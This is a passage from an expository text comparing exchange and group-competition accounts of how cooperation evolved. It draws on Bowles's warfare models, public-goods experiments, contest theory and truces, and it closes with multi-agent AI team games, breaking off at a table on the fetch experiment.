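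Gardner argues that kin selection and group selection divide the same covariance in different ways, and that the decades of dispute between their supporters were largely over nothing. If so, group selection may look redundant. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, report that most biologists accept the equivalence, though a growing number do not. They add that the usual proof covers theories that define a group's fitness as the average fitness of its members, but not those that measure a group's success by how many new groups it founds.

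The equivalence does little to weaken the contest account, because in some kin-selection models the benefit, Hamilton's *b*, comes from beating another group. *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (Lehmann 2011) models when selection favours both attacking neighbours and fighting well against them. In one version the benefit comes from settling the defeated group's land, and in another from using its resources to support a larger population at home. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* describes an earlier model by Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, which suggests that kin selection could lead young men to risk their lives for their groupmates even in large groups where relatedness is low.

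However, the Price equation is not evidence that war shaped human cooperation. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to be told exactly that, but he agrees that the equation makes no predictions. Testing whether war had this effect requires estimating how much war there was.

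### How much war would it take?

Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, made such an estimate. In his model, each group has a chance *k* in every generation of a fight to the finish with another group. The winner takes the loser's territory and splits into two groups. An altruist, meaning someone who helps the group at a net loss to their own reproduction, improves the group's chance of winning. The largest loss that altruists can bear while still becoming more common is

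*c*\* = 2*k*λ[*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*].

Here λ is how steeply a group's chance of winning rises with its share of altruists, *n* is the number of people of one generation in a group, and *F* measures how much groups differ genetically. *F* is 0.36 in the two-group example, but typically about 0.075 in Bowles's data on hunter-gatherers. He estimated *k* from the share of people who die in war, which should be half of *k* because groups lose half of their fights on average.

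Bowles found 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic estimates of that share. They ranged from zero at a site in Niger to 46% at one in Nubia, with an average of 14%. He then applied the formula to three peoples of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where researchers had measured both war deaths and genetic differences. He set *F* at 0.040, *n* at 26 and λ at 2.

| Population | Share of deaths due to war | Largest loss altruists could bear |
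|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 20.7% | 0.133 |
| Tiwi | 10.0% | 0.064 |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 0.029 |

The cooperators in the two-group example lose 0.1, and only the Murngin rate of war would be high enough to sustain cooperation at that loss. But even a loss of 0.03 is substantial, since without conflict between groups it would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in 150 generations.

Some anthropologists doubt that early war was this common. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) counted every killing in the best early descriptions of 21 nomadic hunter-gatherer societies and found 148. Where the sources clearly identified killers and victims, 55% of cases had one killer and one victim. Many of the killings arose from rivalry over a woman, revenge by a victim's family, or a personal quarrel. Ten of the societies had no case with more than one killer. Disputes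 between groups accounted for about a third of all the killings, but three-quarters of those took place among the Tiwi. They concluded that most of the killings were homicides, a few were feuds, and a minority were war.

Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, objected that their count of killings can't show the share of all deaths that war causes, which his model depends on. The Tiwi, exceptional in their sample, were below average in his. He also objected that their sample left out settled hunter-gatherers, who lived in the richest places and, on some evidence, fought a great deal. The societies it included all lived under states that tried to suppress fighting, and in a far steadier climate than that of the last ice age, when droughts and migrations would have brought strangers into contact. Because motives don't matter in his model, Bowles counts it as war even when several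 members of one group kill a member of another over a personal grudge.

Bowles seems right to focus on the share of deaths caused by war, but his estimates of it are uncertain. As he acknowledged, archaeologists may be more likely to publish a burial site with signs of violence, and bones often can't show whether the killer came from another group. Both problems could inflate his estimates, although many arrow wounds leave no mark on bone and so go uncounted. The dispute over these estimates is less decisive than it looks, because the largest loss at which altruism can spread is proportional to the share of deaths caused by war. If that share was only 2% in Arnhem Land, altruism could still spread at a loss of up to 0.013. With less war, only altruism that involves smaller losses can evolve this way. A more serious weakness is λ, which affects the result just as much but, as Bowles conceded,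 can't be measured for hunter-gatherers.

If war had too little effect to explain human cooperation, something else must explain it. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* offers two possible explanations that don't require an enemy: the need to raise children together and the need to find food together.

### Parochial altruism

Bowles's formula takes war as given. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007), which presents an earlier model, tries to explain why groups fight at all. The model simulates 20 groups of 26 people. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or *parochial*, meaning hostile to them. Altruists give up 0.01 to produce 0.02 for the group to share. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups, and parochial people miss these gains. Altruism and parochialism therefore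 each leave a person worse off. Only people with both traits, the *parochial altruists*, go to war.

Each generation, every group meets another. The probability that they meet peacefully is the product of the two groups' tolerant shares, so if half of each group is tolerant, three meetings in four are hostile. A hostile meeting leads to war only if one side looks likely to win. If parochial altruists are 40% of one group and 20% of the other, a hostile meeting has a 20% chance of leading to war. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides and ends in either a draw or a win for the stronger side. After a win, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' offspring take their places.

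Over many thousands of generations, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists, three-quarters of meetings were hostile, and war killed 3.6% of the population per generation. In the peaceful state, only 4% were parochial altruists, and most people were tolerant and selfish. The population occasionally switched between the two, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Neither altruism nor parochialism could become established without the other.

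This result supports the contest account less than it may appear to. The people in the model cannot reciprocate, because they have no reputations and don't remember how others behaved. They also benefit from peaceful dealings automatically, without the temptation to cheat that Bill and Rose faced. So the model shows that war can sustain cooperation that requires individual sacrifice when reciprocity is impossible, but it doesn't test how war and reciprocity would compare if both were possible.

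It also suggests that people's kindness to one another may have come with hostility to everyone else. In *Parochial Altruism*, Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) call these "in-group love" and "out-group hate". Choi and Bowles cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group and punished an ungenerous outsider more severely when the victim was one of their own.

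Evidence that conflict produces both traits together is mixed. In *Cooperation and conflict* (2014), a field study of Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, Antonio Silva and Ruth Mace measured donations to schools and returns of lost letters. Conflict was associated with less help for the other side, but they found no sign that it increased help for people's own side. For *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* (2015), they collected donations before, during and after riots in Belfast. Donations fell during the riots, even those to schools on the donor's own side. Supporters of the model can fairly answer that it describes how dispositions evolve over thousands of years and doesn't require people to become more generous during a riot. But if so, present-day conflicts offer little support for the model even when cooperation does rise.

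Choi and Bowles note that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's parochialism, and they do not claim that people are bound to be hostile. No one has found the genes that their model assumes. If people learn whom to count as one of their own, the group can also grow. The historian and complexity scientist Peter Turchin argues in *Ultrasociety* (2016) that ten thousand years of war made groups grow in this way. In his account, states with institutions that made strangers cooperate conquered states without them, until millions of people lived at peace inside one border.

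In Turchin's account, selection acts on customs and institutions instead of genes, which makes it easier for group competition to work. Neighbouring peoples can differ greatly in their customs even when they intermarry, and a defeated people can adopt the victor's institutions without dying out. In 2013, Turchin and three colleagues simulated the spread of such institutions across Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE, with fighting fiercest where horses and chariots had arrived. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states actually appeared, but 16% when the spread of military technology was left out. This is good evidence that war helped create large states, although rulers who conquer territory can tax and conscript people who never chose to cooperate.

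### Group competition in the laboratory

Experimenters can test whether people contribute more when their group has a rival, though they can't wait for groups to evolve. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) had 192 Finnish students play for real money in anonymous groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 units and could contribute any number of them to a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the four. Students therefore got back half of each unit they contributed themselves. Each student ended the round with 20 units if nobody contributed and 40 if everybody contributed everything.

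Another version of the game added competition. The experimenters paired groups at random, and the group that had contributed less paid the other twice the difference. All the students played ten rounds of each version, with different people each round, and half started with the competitive version.

Competition raised average earnings over ten rounds from 251 units to 333. Earnings could range from 200 with no contributions to 400 with full contributions, so students gave about a quarter of their money without competition and about two-thirds with it. Contributions declined over the rounds in the ordinary game but held nearly steady in the competitive one. Students in the competitive game also reported more anger at groupmates who gave less than they did (14 points more on a 100-point scale). They reported slightly more guilt when they came out ahead, though they had no way to act on either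 feeling.

However, the rules had changed the students' incentives. In the competitive game, each unit contributed returned half a unit from the fund and another half from the contest, so contributing no longer reduced a student's earnings, though it still left the student with less than groupmates who kept their money. The experiment shows that competition can remove a social dilemma, but it is weaker evidence on whether people will make sacrifices because they have a rival.

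In *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* (2017), Matthew Jordan, Jillian Jordan and David Rand argued that a contest works like a threshold, because a group that contributes enough wins a prize. They found that thresholds without a rival group raised contributions as much as competition did. If they are right, many of these experiments show only that people respond to incentives, as an exchange theorist would expect. Majolo and Romero published a commentary on the paper in 2018.

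Research by the psychologist Gary Bornstein suggests that having a rival increases cooperation beyond what the structure of the game explains. Bornstein and Erev (1994), in *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*, reviewed three experiments and concluded that part of the increase came from people's motivation. In an experiment by Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef, also published in 1994, people played in groups of three with or without a rival group. Contributing reduced a player's own earnings by the same amount in both cases, but players contributed almost twice as often when they had a rival.

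Knowing how another group is doing does not seem to be enough alone to increase cooperation. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002), in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, used a game in which everyone's pay depends on the lowest effort in the group, so nobody wants to work harder than the laziest member. Effort rose when only the group with the higher minimum was paid in full, but it did not rise in the same way when groups merely learned each other's results. This game is a coordination problem, not a social dilemma, but Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, found a similar pattern in a social dilemma. Contributions became very high when the lowest-earning groups had to leave the game, but not when groups were only compared or when the lowest-earning individuals were eliminated.

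The finding holds under different rules. *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* compares five experiments whose prizes range from a single bonus for the top group to transfers from losers to winners, and competition raised contributions in each. Competition also worked outside the laboratory, when Ido Erev, Bornstein and Roni Galili (1993) paid groups of young people to pick oranges. When group members shared their earnings equally, they picked about 30 percent less than when each was paid for their own oranges, and competition between teams made up the loss.

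In nearly all these games the winners share the prize equally, which may be their least realistic feature. *Between-group competition elicits within-group cooperation in children* points out that in war, fighters may share the risks while leaders take most of the gains. A villager who expects the headman to keep any fishing grounds captured in a raid has much less reason to join it.

### Truces and the waste of fighting

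Rivalry can also lead enemies to cooperate. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. Everyone therefore can hope to win and has reason to fear attack, and without a government people live in a state of war in which farming and trade are hardly worth the effort. Fear of death gives them a reason to make peace, but Hobbes thought a promise to stop fighting was worth little unless a ruler could enforce it.

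Economists have since put numbers on the reason for making peace. The usual model comes from Gordon Tullock, who was studying the money people spend to win favours from governments, and Hausken (1995) is among those who extended it to conflict between groups. In a *Tullock contest*, each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Suppose two villages compete for fishing grounds worth *V*. If one spends *x* and the other *y*, the first can expect

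*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

The village will add effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by only one unit, which happens when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. The other village reasons the same way. Because the villages are alike, *x* equals *y*, and each puts in *V*/4. Each wins half the time and is left with *V*/4 on average after subtracting its effort. If they had divided the grounds equally without a fight, each would have had *V*/2.

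When *n* rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Three villages would each spend 2*V*/9, using up two-thirds of the prize's value between them. Each is left with *V*/9, compared with *V*/3 if they had split the prize equally without fighting. The model applies to any rivals that use their own resources to compete, including firms and AI agents.

A truce is therefore valuable, but it isn't stable in a single meeting. If two villages disarm, either can take the whole prize with a tiny force. The temptation T is then close to *V*, the reward R for keeping the truce is *V*/2, the punishment P is *V*/4, and a village that disarms alone gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both villages respond to any attack by fighting in every later round, Axelrod's analysis implies that the truce can last when the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which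 is two-thirds here. For *n* rivals the chance must be at least *n*/(*n* + 1), or three-quarters for three villages. A truce is therefore harder to sustain among more rivals, even though they waste more by fighting.

The contest gives rivals something to gain from a truce, and reciprocity keeps them to it, as it did for the soldiers in the trenches. Some researchers expect repeated dealings and competition between groups to produce more cooperation together than the sum of their separate effects. They call this super-additive cooperation.

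Hirshleifer studied how the result depends on the technology of war. His version raises each side's effort to a power *d*, so a higher *d* gives a larger advantage to whoever spends slightly more. Two equal rivals then each spend *dV*/4, and when *d* reaches 2, they use up the whole prize. A truce is then worth more and is easier to maintain, because the required chance of another round falls from two-thirds to one half. This assumes that the village under attack survives to retaliate. If a surprise attack could destroy it, the threat of later fighting would not deter an attacker, and both villages would be back in the situation Hobbes described.

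The two mechanisms also work against each other. The calculation above treats each village as a single decision-maker. If each instead had ten selfish villagers who would share the prize equally, each villager would bear the full cost of his own effort but receive only a tenth of the gain. In equilibrium, each village would spend only *V*/40 in total. Together the villages would waste a twentieth of the prize, compared with half if each village were united. Bornstein built this conflict into many of his experiments, which he called team games and reviewed in *Intergroup Conflict* (2002). In one of them, the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, each team gains if its members contribute, but everyone in both teams would be better off if nobody did.

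People often compete harder than the theory predicts. Klaus Abbink and colleagues (2010) had groups and individuals compete in Tullock contests for money. Both spent well above the equilibrium level, and groups spent more than individuals. By the end, the groups' losses were about two and a half times the predicted level. When members could punish one another, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, losses rose to almost nine times the predicted level. Punishment made members cooperate more within their groups, and the larger losses gave both sides much more to gain from a truce.

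## Where the two accounts make different predictions

Two villages that cooperate because of an enemy may look just like two that cooperate for profit. To tell them apart, an observer has to change their circumstances and see whether they keep cooperating. The table lists four such changes. It covers the contest account only for competition between groups, because truces between enemies raise a separate problem.

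| Change | Exchange account | Contest account |
|---|---|---|
| The rival group disappears | Cooperation continues, because the gains from dealing remain | Cooperation declines, either at once or over many generations |
| People will not meet again or hear how others behaved | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation continues as long as groupmates win or lose together |
| An outsider offers a profitable deal | People accept if they expect to deal with the outsider again | People refuse deals that strengthen a rival |
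| The group grows | Cooperation gets harder, unless people know each other's reputations | Each member has less reason to cooperate, though large groups win more fights |

The contest account makes two predictions about what happens when a rival is removed. If people cooperate in response to a present enemy, they should stop soon after the enemy has gone. If war bred a cooperative disposition over thousands of years, that disposition would fade just as slowly in peacetime, which could take nearly 4,000 years by Bowles's figures. Cooperation that outlasts an enemy by ten years is therefore evidence against only the first prediction.

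Experimenters also have to decide what counts as a rival. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, found that people contributed more when they could compare their group with another, even though the other group's results did not affect theirs. In the experiment by Eckel and colleagues, comparison alone did not produce very high contributions. If comparison is sometimes enough to raise contributions, removing the other group's power to do harm does not fully eliminate the rivalry.

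The two accounts' predictions differ more sharply when agents can neither expect to meet again nor build reputations. In the simulations of *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024), direct reciprocity failed when players had very few interactions, but indirect reciprocity, which relies on reputation, still sustained cooperation. Puurtinen and Mappes's experiment came close to testing the accounts under these conditions, because students who changed groups every round could not count on a groupmate to return a favour. Competition still raised contributions, so rivalry can evidently replace repeated meetings, at least when it also changes the payoff from contributing.

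The clearest cases of exchange with outsiders are between species. Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, studied cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other reef fish but sometimes cheat by taking a bite of mucus. The other fish can stay or leave. Cleaners and the fish they clean have no common group to defend, so the exchange account explains their interactions much more easily than the contest account does.

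A group can lose by trading with an outsider who might become an enemy. Suppose two villages each own goods worth 10, and each village's chance of winning a later fight equals its share of their combined wealth. A trade would bring the first village 2 and the second 4. The first village's chance of winning would then fall from 10/20 to 12/26, a drop of 1/26. If the prize is worth more than 52, the village's expected loss in the fight is greater than its gain from the trade. A trade worth 2 to each would leave the chances even. Fear of a rival is therefore a reason to refuse deals that favor the rival, but people would refuse all deals with outsiders only if they had something like Choi and Bowles's parochialism.

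Both accounts can predict that people will favour their own group, so favouritism alone does not show that rivalry is at work. The exchange account can predict it because people usually meet members of their own group again, which gives them a reason to treat them better than strangers. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) note this overlap in *Super-additive cooperation*. A useful test needs an outsider whom people expect to meet as often as members of their own group.

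Group size is the weakest of the four tests. In Bowles's formula, making groups ten times larger would reduce the loss that Murngin altruists could bear from 0.133 to about 0.075, even if the genetic differences between groups stayed the same. Both accounts therefore predict that growth makes cooperation harder, though for different reasons. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) reports an experiment designed to isolate one of these reasons. It varies the number of players but keeps constant how patient they must be for cooperation to be an equilibrium, so any effect of size must come from something other than the patience required.

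A larger group need not reduce cooperation when people deal in pairs. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, participants cooperated more as their group grew, although they copied their partner's last move less often. They could also regularly exclude a partner from the group, which may have given everyone a reason to seem reliable.

A two-player zero-sum game can't distinguish the two accounts, since both predict no cooperation. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) found that simulated players still cooperated when the helper lost 99.7% as much as the other player gained. At 100%, the game becomes zero-sum, and the exchange account predicts no cooperation because returning help no longer leaves either player better off. On the contest account, a player in such a game has no teammates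 to help, and a truce saves nothing because fighting destroys nothing. An AI agent that never cooperates in chess is therefore not evidence for either account.

### Is a truce an exchange?

One can describe a truce as a trade in which each side agrees to stop attacking if the other does too. If a truce is nothing more than such a trade, the dispute between the two accounts is partly about words.

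The payoffs support this reading. The truce over the fishing grounds and the swap of Bill and Rose's caps are both prisoner's dilemmas, and the same threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in both. They differ in degree, since the truce requires a two-thirds chance of another round and the swap requires only a one-third chance.

The accounts still differ on where the gain comes from, and the source of the gain affects how people behave. One difference is what happens without a deal. If Rose refuses to swap, Bill still has his own cap, but a village that refuses a truce can harm its neighbour, and it can prepare to do more harm. Suppose the fishing grounds are worth 4 and the villages divide whatever peace saves them equally. If war would leave each with 1, peace saves 2 in total and each ends up with 2. If the first village buys better weapons, so that war would leave it with 1.5 and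 its neighbour with 0.5, peace still saves 2, but the shares become 2.5 and 1.5. The first village comes out ahead if the weapons cost less than 0.5, even if it never uses them, so villages at peace have a reason to keep arming. Rose can get better terms by finding someone else with a blue cap, but threatening to ruin Bill's cap would turn the trade into a contest.

It also matters who created the danger. Villagers who build a harbour wall exchange labour to protect one another from the sea, whereas villages that sign a truce protect one another from their own attacks. If one village began burning its neighbour's boats in order to be paid to stop, the neighbour would be buying relief from a harm that the seller had caused. Both accounts apply to an alliance against a third village, since the allies exchange help that they need only because they have an enemy.

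The two accounts differ most clearly in how each side would do without the other. Without Rose, Bill would have 1 instead of 3, so he has a reason to want her to stay in business. Either village would be better off if the other disappeared, because it would have the whole of the fishing grounds, worth 4 instead of 2. The truce would end if either village had a certain way to destroy the other at little loss to itself, whereas Bill would lose 2 in every later round if he destroyed Rose's business.

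By this standard, the truce in the trenches belongs to the contest account, even though reciprocity sustained it, because the soldiers on each side would have been better off if the other side had stayed at home. Whether the parties would welcome each other's disappearance is a factual question that doesn't depend on whether we call the truce an exchange. Villages that both trade with and threaten each other are harder to classify, and the best evidence would be what they did if the trade stopped.

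### Competing to be chosen

Partner choice is the hardest case to classify, because people compete for the chance to cooperate with someone else. The biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein analysed such competition in *Biological Markets* (1994). In their theory, animals of one kind offer something that another kind needs, and the terms of the exchange depend on supply and demand.

For example, a load of timber might be worth 4 to a fisherman and cost a woodcutter 1 to cut. If there is only one fisherman and one woodcutter, they might split the gain of 3 equally by trading at a price of 2.5. If two fishermen want the same load, they will outbid each other until the price is close to 4 and the woodcutter has nearly all the gain.

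Gilbert Roberts applied similar reasoning to generosity in *Competitive Altruism* (1998). If people can watch one another before choosing partners, each has a reason to give more than the others, since the most generous will attract the best partners. The giver is rewarded later by whoever chooses him as a partner, even if the recipient never returns the gift.

Rivalry makes people more generous here, as the contest account predicts. But if the second fisherman leaves, the first still buys timber and pays less for it. If the woodcutter leaves, there is no cooperation, because the fishermen had no reason to help each other. So in a biological market, exchange explains why there is a deal and rivalry its terms. Competitive altruism is closer to the contest account, because some gifts would not be made without rivals to outdo.

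Partner choice can also make cooperation harder. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) points out that partners are less able to discipline each other when people can leave for someone else. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, someone who defects and leaves before the other can retaliate gets 5 points every round if new partners always cooperate from the first round. One remedy is for new partners to defect for the first few rounds. After two such rounds at 1 point each, someone who then defects against a cooperating partner and leaves averages 2.3 points a round, less than the 3 from staying and cooperating. But both partners lose points in those early rounds, even when neither intends to cheat.

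### Super-additive cooperation

The two accounts can both be true, since most people live in groups whose members meet every day and which also have rivals. Efferson and colleagues argue that repeated interaction and group competition produce cooperation only when combined.

They simulated 40 groups of 24 people playing a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players can cooperate by degrees. Each player starts with one unit. The first player can send any part of it to the second, who receives double that amount. The second can then send back any part of her own original unit, which is also doubled. Both end with 2 if they send everything and 1 if they send nothing. If one sends everything and the other sends nothing, the sender ends with 0 and the other with 3.

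People in the model inherit an opening transfer and a rule for answering their partner's last transfer. *Escalators* send back more than they received, where possible, so two of them build up to full cooperation. *De-escalators* send back less, so two of them end up transferring nothing. *Ambiguous reciprocators* answer small transfers with larger ones and large transfers with smaller ones, so two of them settle at a level in between.

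Under repetition alone, cooperation collapses because of ambiguous reciprocity. In a numerical example, a strict escalator answers a transfer of nothing with 0.2, a lenient one answers it with 0.8, and both answer a full transfer with a full transfer. Escalators of either kind get 2 per round from one another, so selection hardly affects how lenient they are, and the population drifts. An ambiguous reciprocator whose answers run from 0.3 to 0.7 settles at about 1.7 per round against a strict escalator and so can't spread. Against a lenient one, it gets about 2.2, so ambiguous reciprocators become common. They get only 1.5 from one another, while a selfish player, who sends nothing, gets 1.6 from them. Selfish players then take over, and everyone ends up with 1.

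The simulated populations followed much the same course, with de-escalators displacing the ambiguous reciprocators. Playing 1,000 rounds instead of 100 made little or no difference. Cooperation lasted when ambiguous strategies were ruled out, but not when players could also make mistakes.

Group competition alone failed for different reasons. In this scenario, people met each partner only once, and neighbouring groups sometimes competed, with the richer group more likely to win. Cooperation evolved only when three conditions held together: few people could move between groups, small differences in wealth strongly affected which group won, and people moved before they played the game. If they moved afterwards, they took their gains with them, and a cooperative group lost the wealth it needed to win. Cooperative groups could also end up competing against their own equally cooperative offshoots.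 Efferson and colleagues conclude that counting ancient war deaths, as Bowles and his critics do, cannot settle how far war favoured cooperation, because the answer also depends on which groups fought each other and who died.

With both mechanisms present, cooperation often far exceeded the sum of their separate effects. Repetition gives a group two stable patterns, in which everybody either escalates or de-escalates. Cooperative groups are richer and win more often, which protects the cooperative pattern against drift. This works even when groups are very similar; in the simulations, differences between groups made up only about 4–7% of the total variation in strategies. Across 936 combinations of conditions, with 50 simulated populations for each, the two mechanisms together produced high cooperation under a much wider range of conditions than either alone, though not always. The simulated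 individuals evolved to be generous towards their own group and to de-escalate with outsiders.

### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues looked for the same pattern among the Perepka and the Ngenika, two farming peoples of the Western Highlands who lived about 30 kilometres apart and had no memory of hostilities with each other. Pairs of adults played one round of the same game. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal labour, and the experimenter doubled whatever they sent. Before learning what the first player had sent, the second player said how much she would return for each possible amount. Players knew their partner's group but not who the partner was.

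In the working-paper version, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues' *Super-Additive Cooperation* (2022), 36 first players had a partner from their own group and 37 had an outsider. For second players, the numbers were 36 and 34. First players sent much more to their own group, and their odds of sending more than any given amount were 6.3 times as high as with outsiders. Second players returned more when they had received more, whichever group their partner came from. But they escalated with their own group and de-escalated with outsiders, and their odds of returning more than any given amount were 4.7 times as high with their own group.

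In the simulations, only the combination of repetition and group competition regularly produced this pattern. The researchers infer that human social motives evolved under both. However, the participants played only once, and the experiment varied only the partner's group, so the inference depends on the model. A villager might be generous to his own people simply because he has learned since childhood that they return favours. The data show clear favouritism even without remembered hostility, but not its origin.

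### How far the model can be trusted

Defenders of the exchange account had partly anticipated the challenge. Replying to an earlier critic, Delton and Krasnow (2014) explained that they had assumed reciprocity existed, as leading supporters of cultural selection also did, and had not tried to show how it first evolved. They had asked how people would behave when unsure whether they would meet again. If Efferson and colleagues are right, the assumption that reciprocity existed needs more justification than repeated interaction alone can provide.

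Nowak's simulations suggest that repetition may be enough for cooperation after all. In populations of 100, players failed to cooperate in many of the prisoner's dilemmas he tried. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1%, they reached the maximum payoff in every one, even if they remembered only the last round. He also found that cooperation usually breaks down because reciprocators drift into being too lenient. In a large population with many mutants, players use a wide mix of strategies, which slows this drift.

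Nowak's players can only cooperate or defect in each round, so his result doesn't show that reciprocity would survive when people can cooperate by degrees. The result also depends on which strategies mutation produces. In his main simulations, many new strategies almost always or almost never cooperated after a given outcome. Without that bias, few games reached the maximum payoff.

The results of both models therefore depend heavily on which strategies they allow. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes principles for choosing them, the first being that they should be unbiased and computationally equivalent. By that standard, Efferson and colleagues were right to include ambiguous reciprocity, because it is no more complicated than escalation. But their claim that repetition alone cannot explain the evolution of cooperation is too strong, since it seems to do so in Nowak's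 model.

### The two-by-two design

The cleanest test is to vary repetition and group competition separately, so that there are four conditions.

| | No rival group | Rival group |
|---|---|---|
| **Partners meet once** | Both accounts predict little cooperation | The contest account predicts high cooperation, the exchange account little |
| **Partners meet repeatedly** | The exchange account predicts high cooperation, the contest account little | Both accounts predict high cooperation; super-additivity means more than the separate effects add up to |

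A test for super-additive cooperation needs all four conditions. Suppose people cooperate 30% of the time with repetition alone, 25% with competition alone and 50% with both. If they never cooperate when both are absent, the separate effects are 30 and 25 points, which add up to 55. This is more than the combined effect of 50, so cooperation is not super-additive. If they cooperate 20% of the time when both are absent, the separate effects are only 10 and 5 points and the combined effect is 30, so the same three results show strong super-additivity.

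A good experiment would also keep the payoff from contributing the same with and without a rival. Otherwise, as in Puurtinen and Mappes's experiment, people might contribute more simply because it costs them less. The single-meeting conditions must rule out reputation, and cooperation must start low enough to have room to rise. If each mechanism alone raised cooperation from 10% to 70%, their separate effects would add up to 120 percentage points, and the combined effect could not exceed that sum because cooperation could rise by at most 90 points.

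Efferson and colleagues simulated all four conditions, but nobody can rerun human evolution without war or without neighbours. Experimenters can come closer to that with AI agents, which they can restart under each condition. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tests part of the design on teams of language models.

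## Whether competition between teams makes AI agents cooperate

Researchers had put AI agents into competing teams well before Tonini and Galke did so with language models. Around 2018 and 2019, several laboratories trained agents from scratch to win team games, and the agents developed teamwork that nobody had programmed.

### Soccer, Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained simulated soccer players in teams of two. Each match ended at the first goal or after 45 seconds. They kept a population of 32 agents and drew four at random for each match, so an agent had to play with many different teammates.

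Each agent received a reward when its team scored and a penalty when it conceded. Goals are rare early in training, so the agents also received small rewards for running towards the ball and for the ball moving towards the opponents' goal. The reward for running towards the ball works against teamwork because it encourages both teammates to chase the ball at once. But the weights on these rewards could change, because agents that tended to lose copied the networks and reward weights of stronger ones, with small random changes. The weight on chasing the ball soon fell.

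The agents began by moving at random, then chased the ball, and later spread out across the pitch. The total number of passes stayed about the same, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance. Liu and colleagues also altered what an agent could see of the other players' positions and measured how much its choice of action changed. A teammate's position came to affect the choice more than either opponent's did. In a staged test, a player had the ball in front of two opponents, with a teammate off to one side. Early in training the player always dribbled, wherever the teammate was, but later it passed.

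*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained in teams of two to play Capture the Flag, in which each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. The agents could not communicate outside the game. Their rewards came from 13 kinds of event, such as capturing a flag, tagging an opponent or having a teammate capture a flag. Each agent had its own weights for these events, and weaker agents copied the weights of agents that won more often. An agent could therefore come to give a teammate's capture a high weight if that helped the team win.

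The researchers cut games into two-second pieces and had a computer sort them into 32 types of behaviour. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base became more common towards the end. So agents that stay close together are not necessarily the best team. OpenAI's developers noticed that the agents they trained for Dota 2, a game for two teams of five, also tended to move around as a group, which brought quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere on the map.

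Jaderberg and colleagues also tested their agents with 40 human players. Pairs of humans captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than pairs of agents. The agents could play alongside humans they had never met. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had an estimated 5% chance of winning.

In hide-and-seek, the hiders are rewarded as a team if all of them are out of sight and penalized if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite reward. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) identified six successive phases of strategy. For example, hiders learned to build shelters out of several movable boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over obstacles. Each new strategy pressured the other team to adapt. Most of the evidence of teamwork comes from these joint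 strategies, which the paper describes as requiring coordination.

Researchers have since applied team competition to physical robots. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) describes attackers and defenders that train in turn, each against a pool of the other side's earlier versions. The first attackers face defenders that move at random or chase the ball. Two reduced versions of the system, labelled "Walk" and "Walk+Dribble", sometimes found no effective strategy even after long training, so having an opponent does not guarantee that a team learns to play well.

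### When teammates share the reward

In all these games, teammates win or lose together, so a soccer agent that passes to a better-placed teammate raises its own expected reward and sacrifices nothing. Cooperation benefits both players because the designers gave them the same goal. It would benefit them just as much if they had to move a heavy load together with no opposing team.

Agents stop learning from a fixed task once they have mastered it, but a rival team that is also learning keeps making the task harder. This added difficulty could explain why competition produces such elaborate teamwork, even if competing gives teammates no extra motive to help each other.

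One way to test this is to remove the opposing team. Jaderberg and colleagues did so in a game they called fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. They had pairs of agents play it on maps the agents had never seen and counted the flags each pair captured.

| Agent | Trained against opponents | Trained only on fetch |
|---|---|---|
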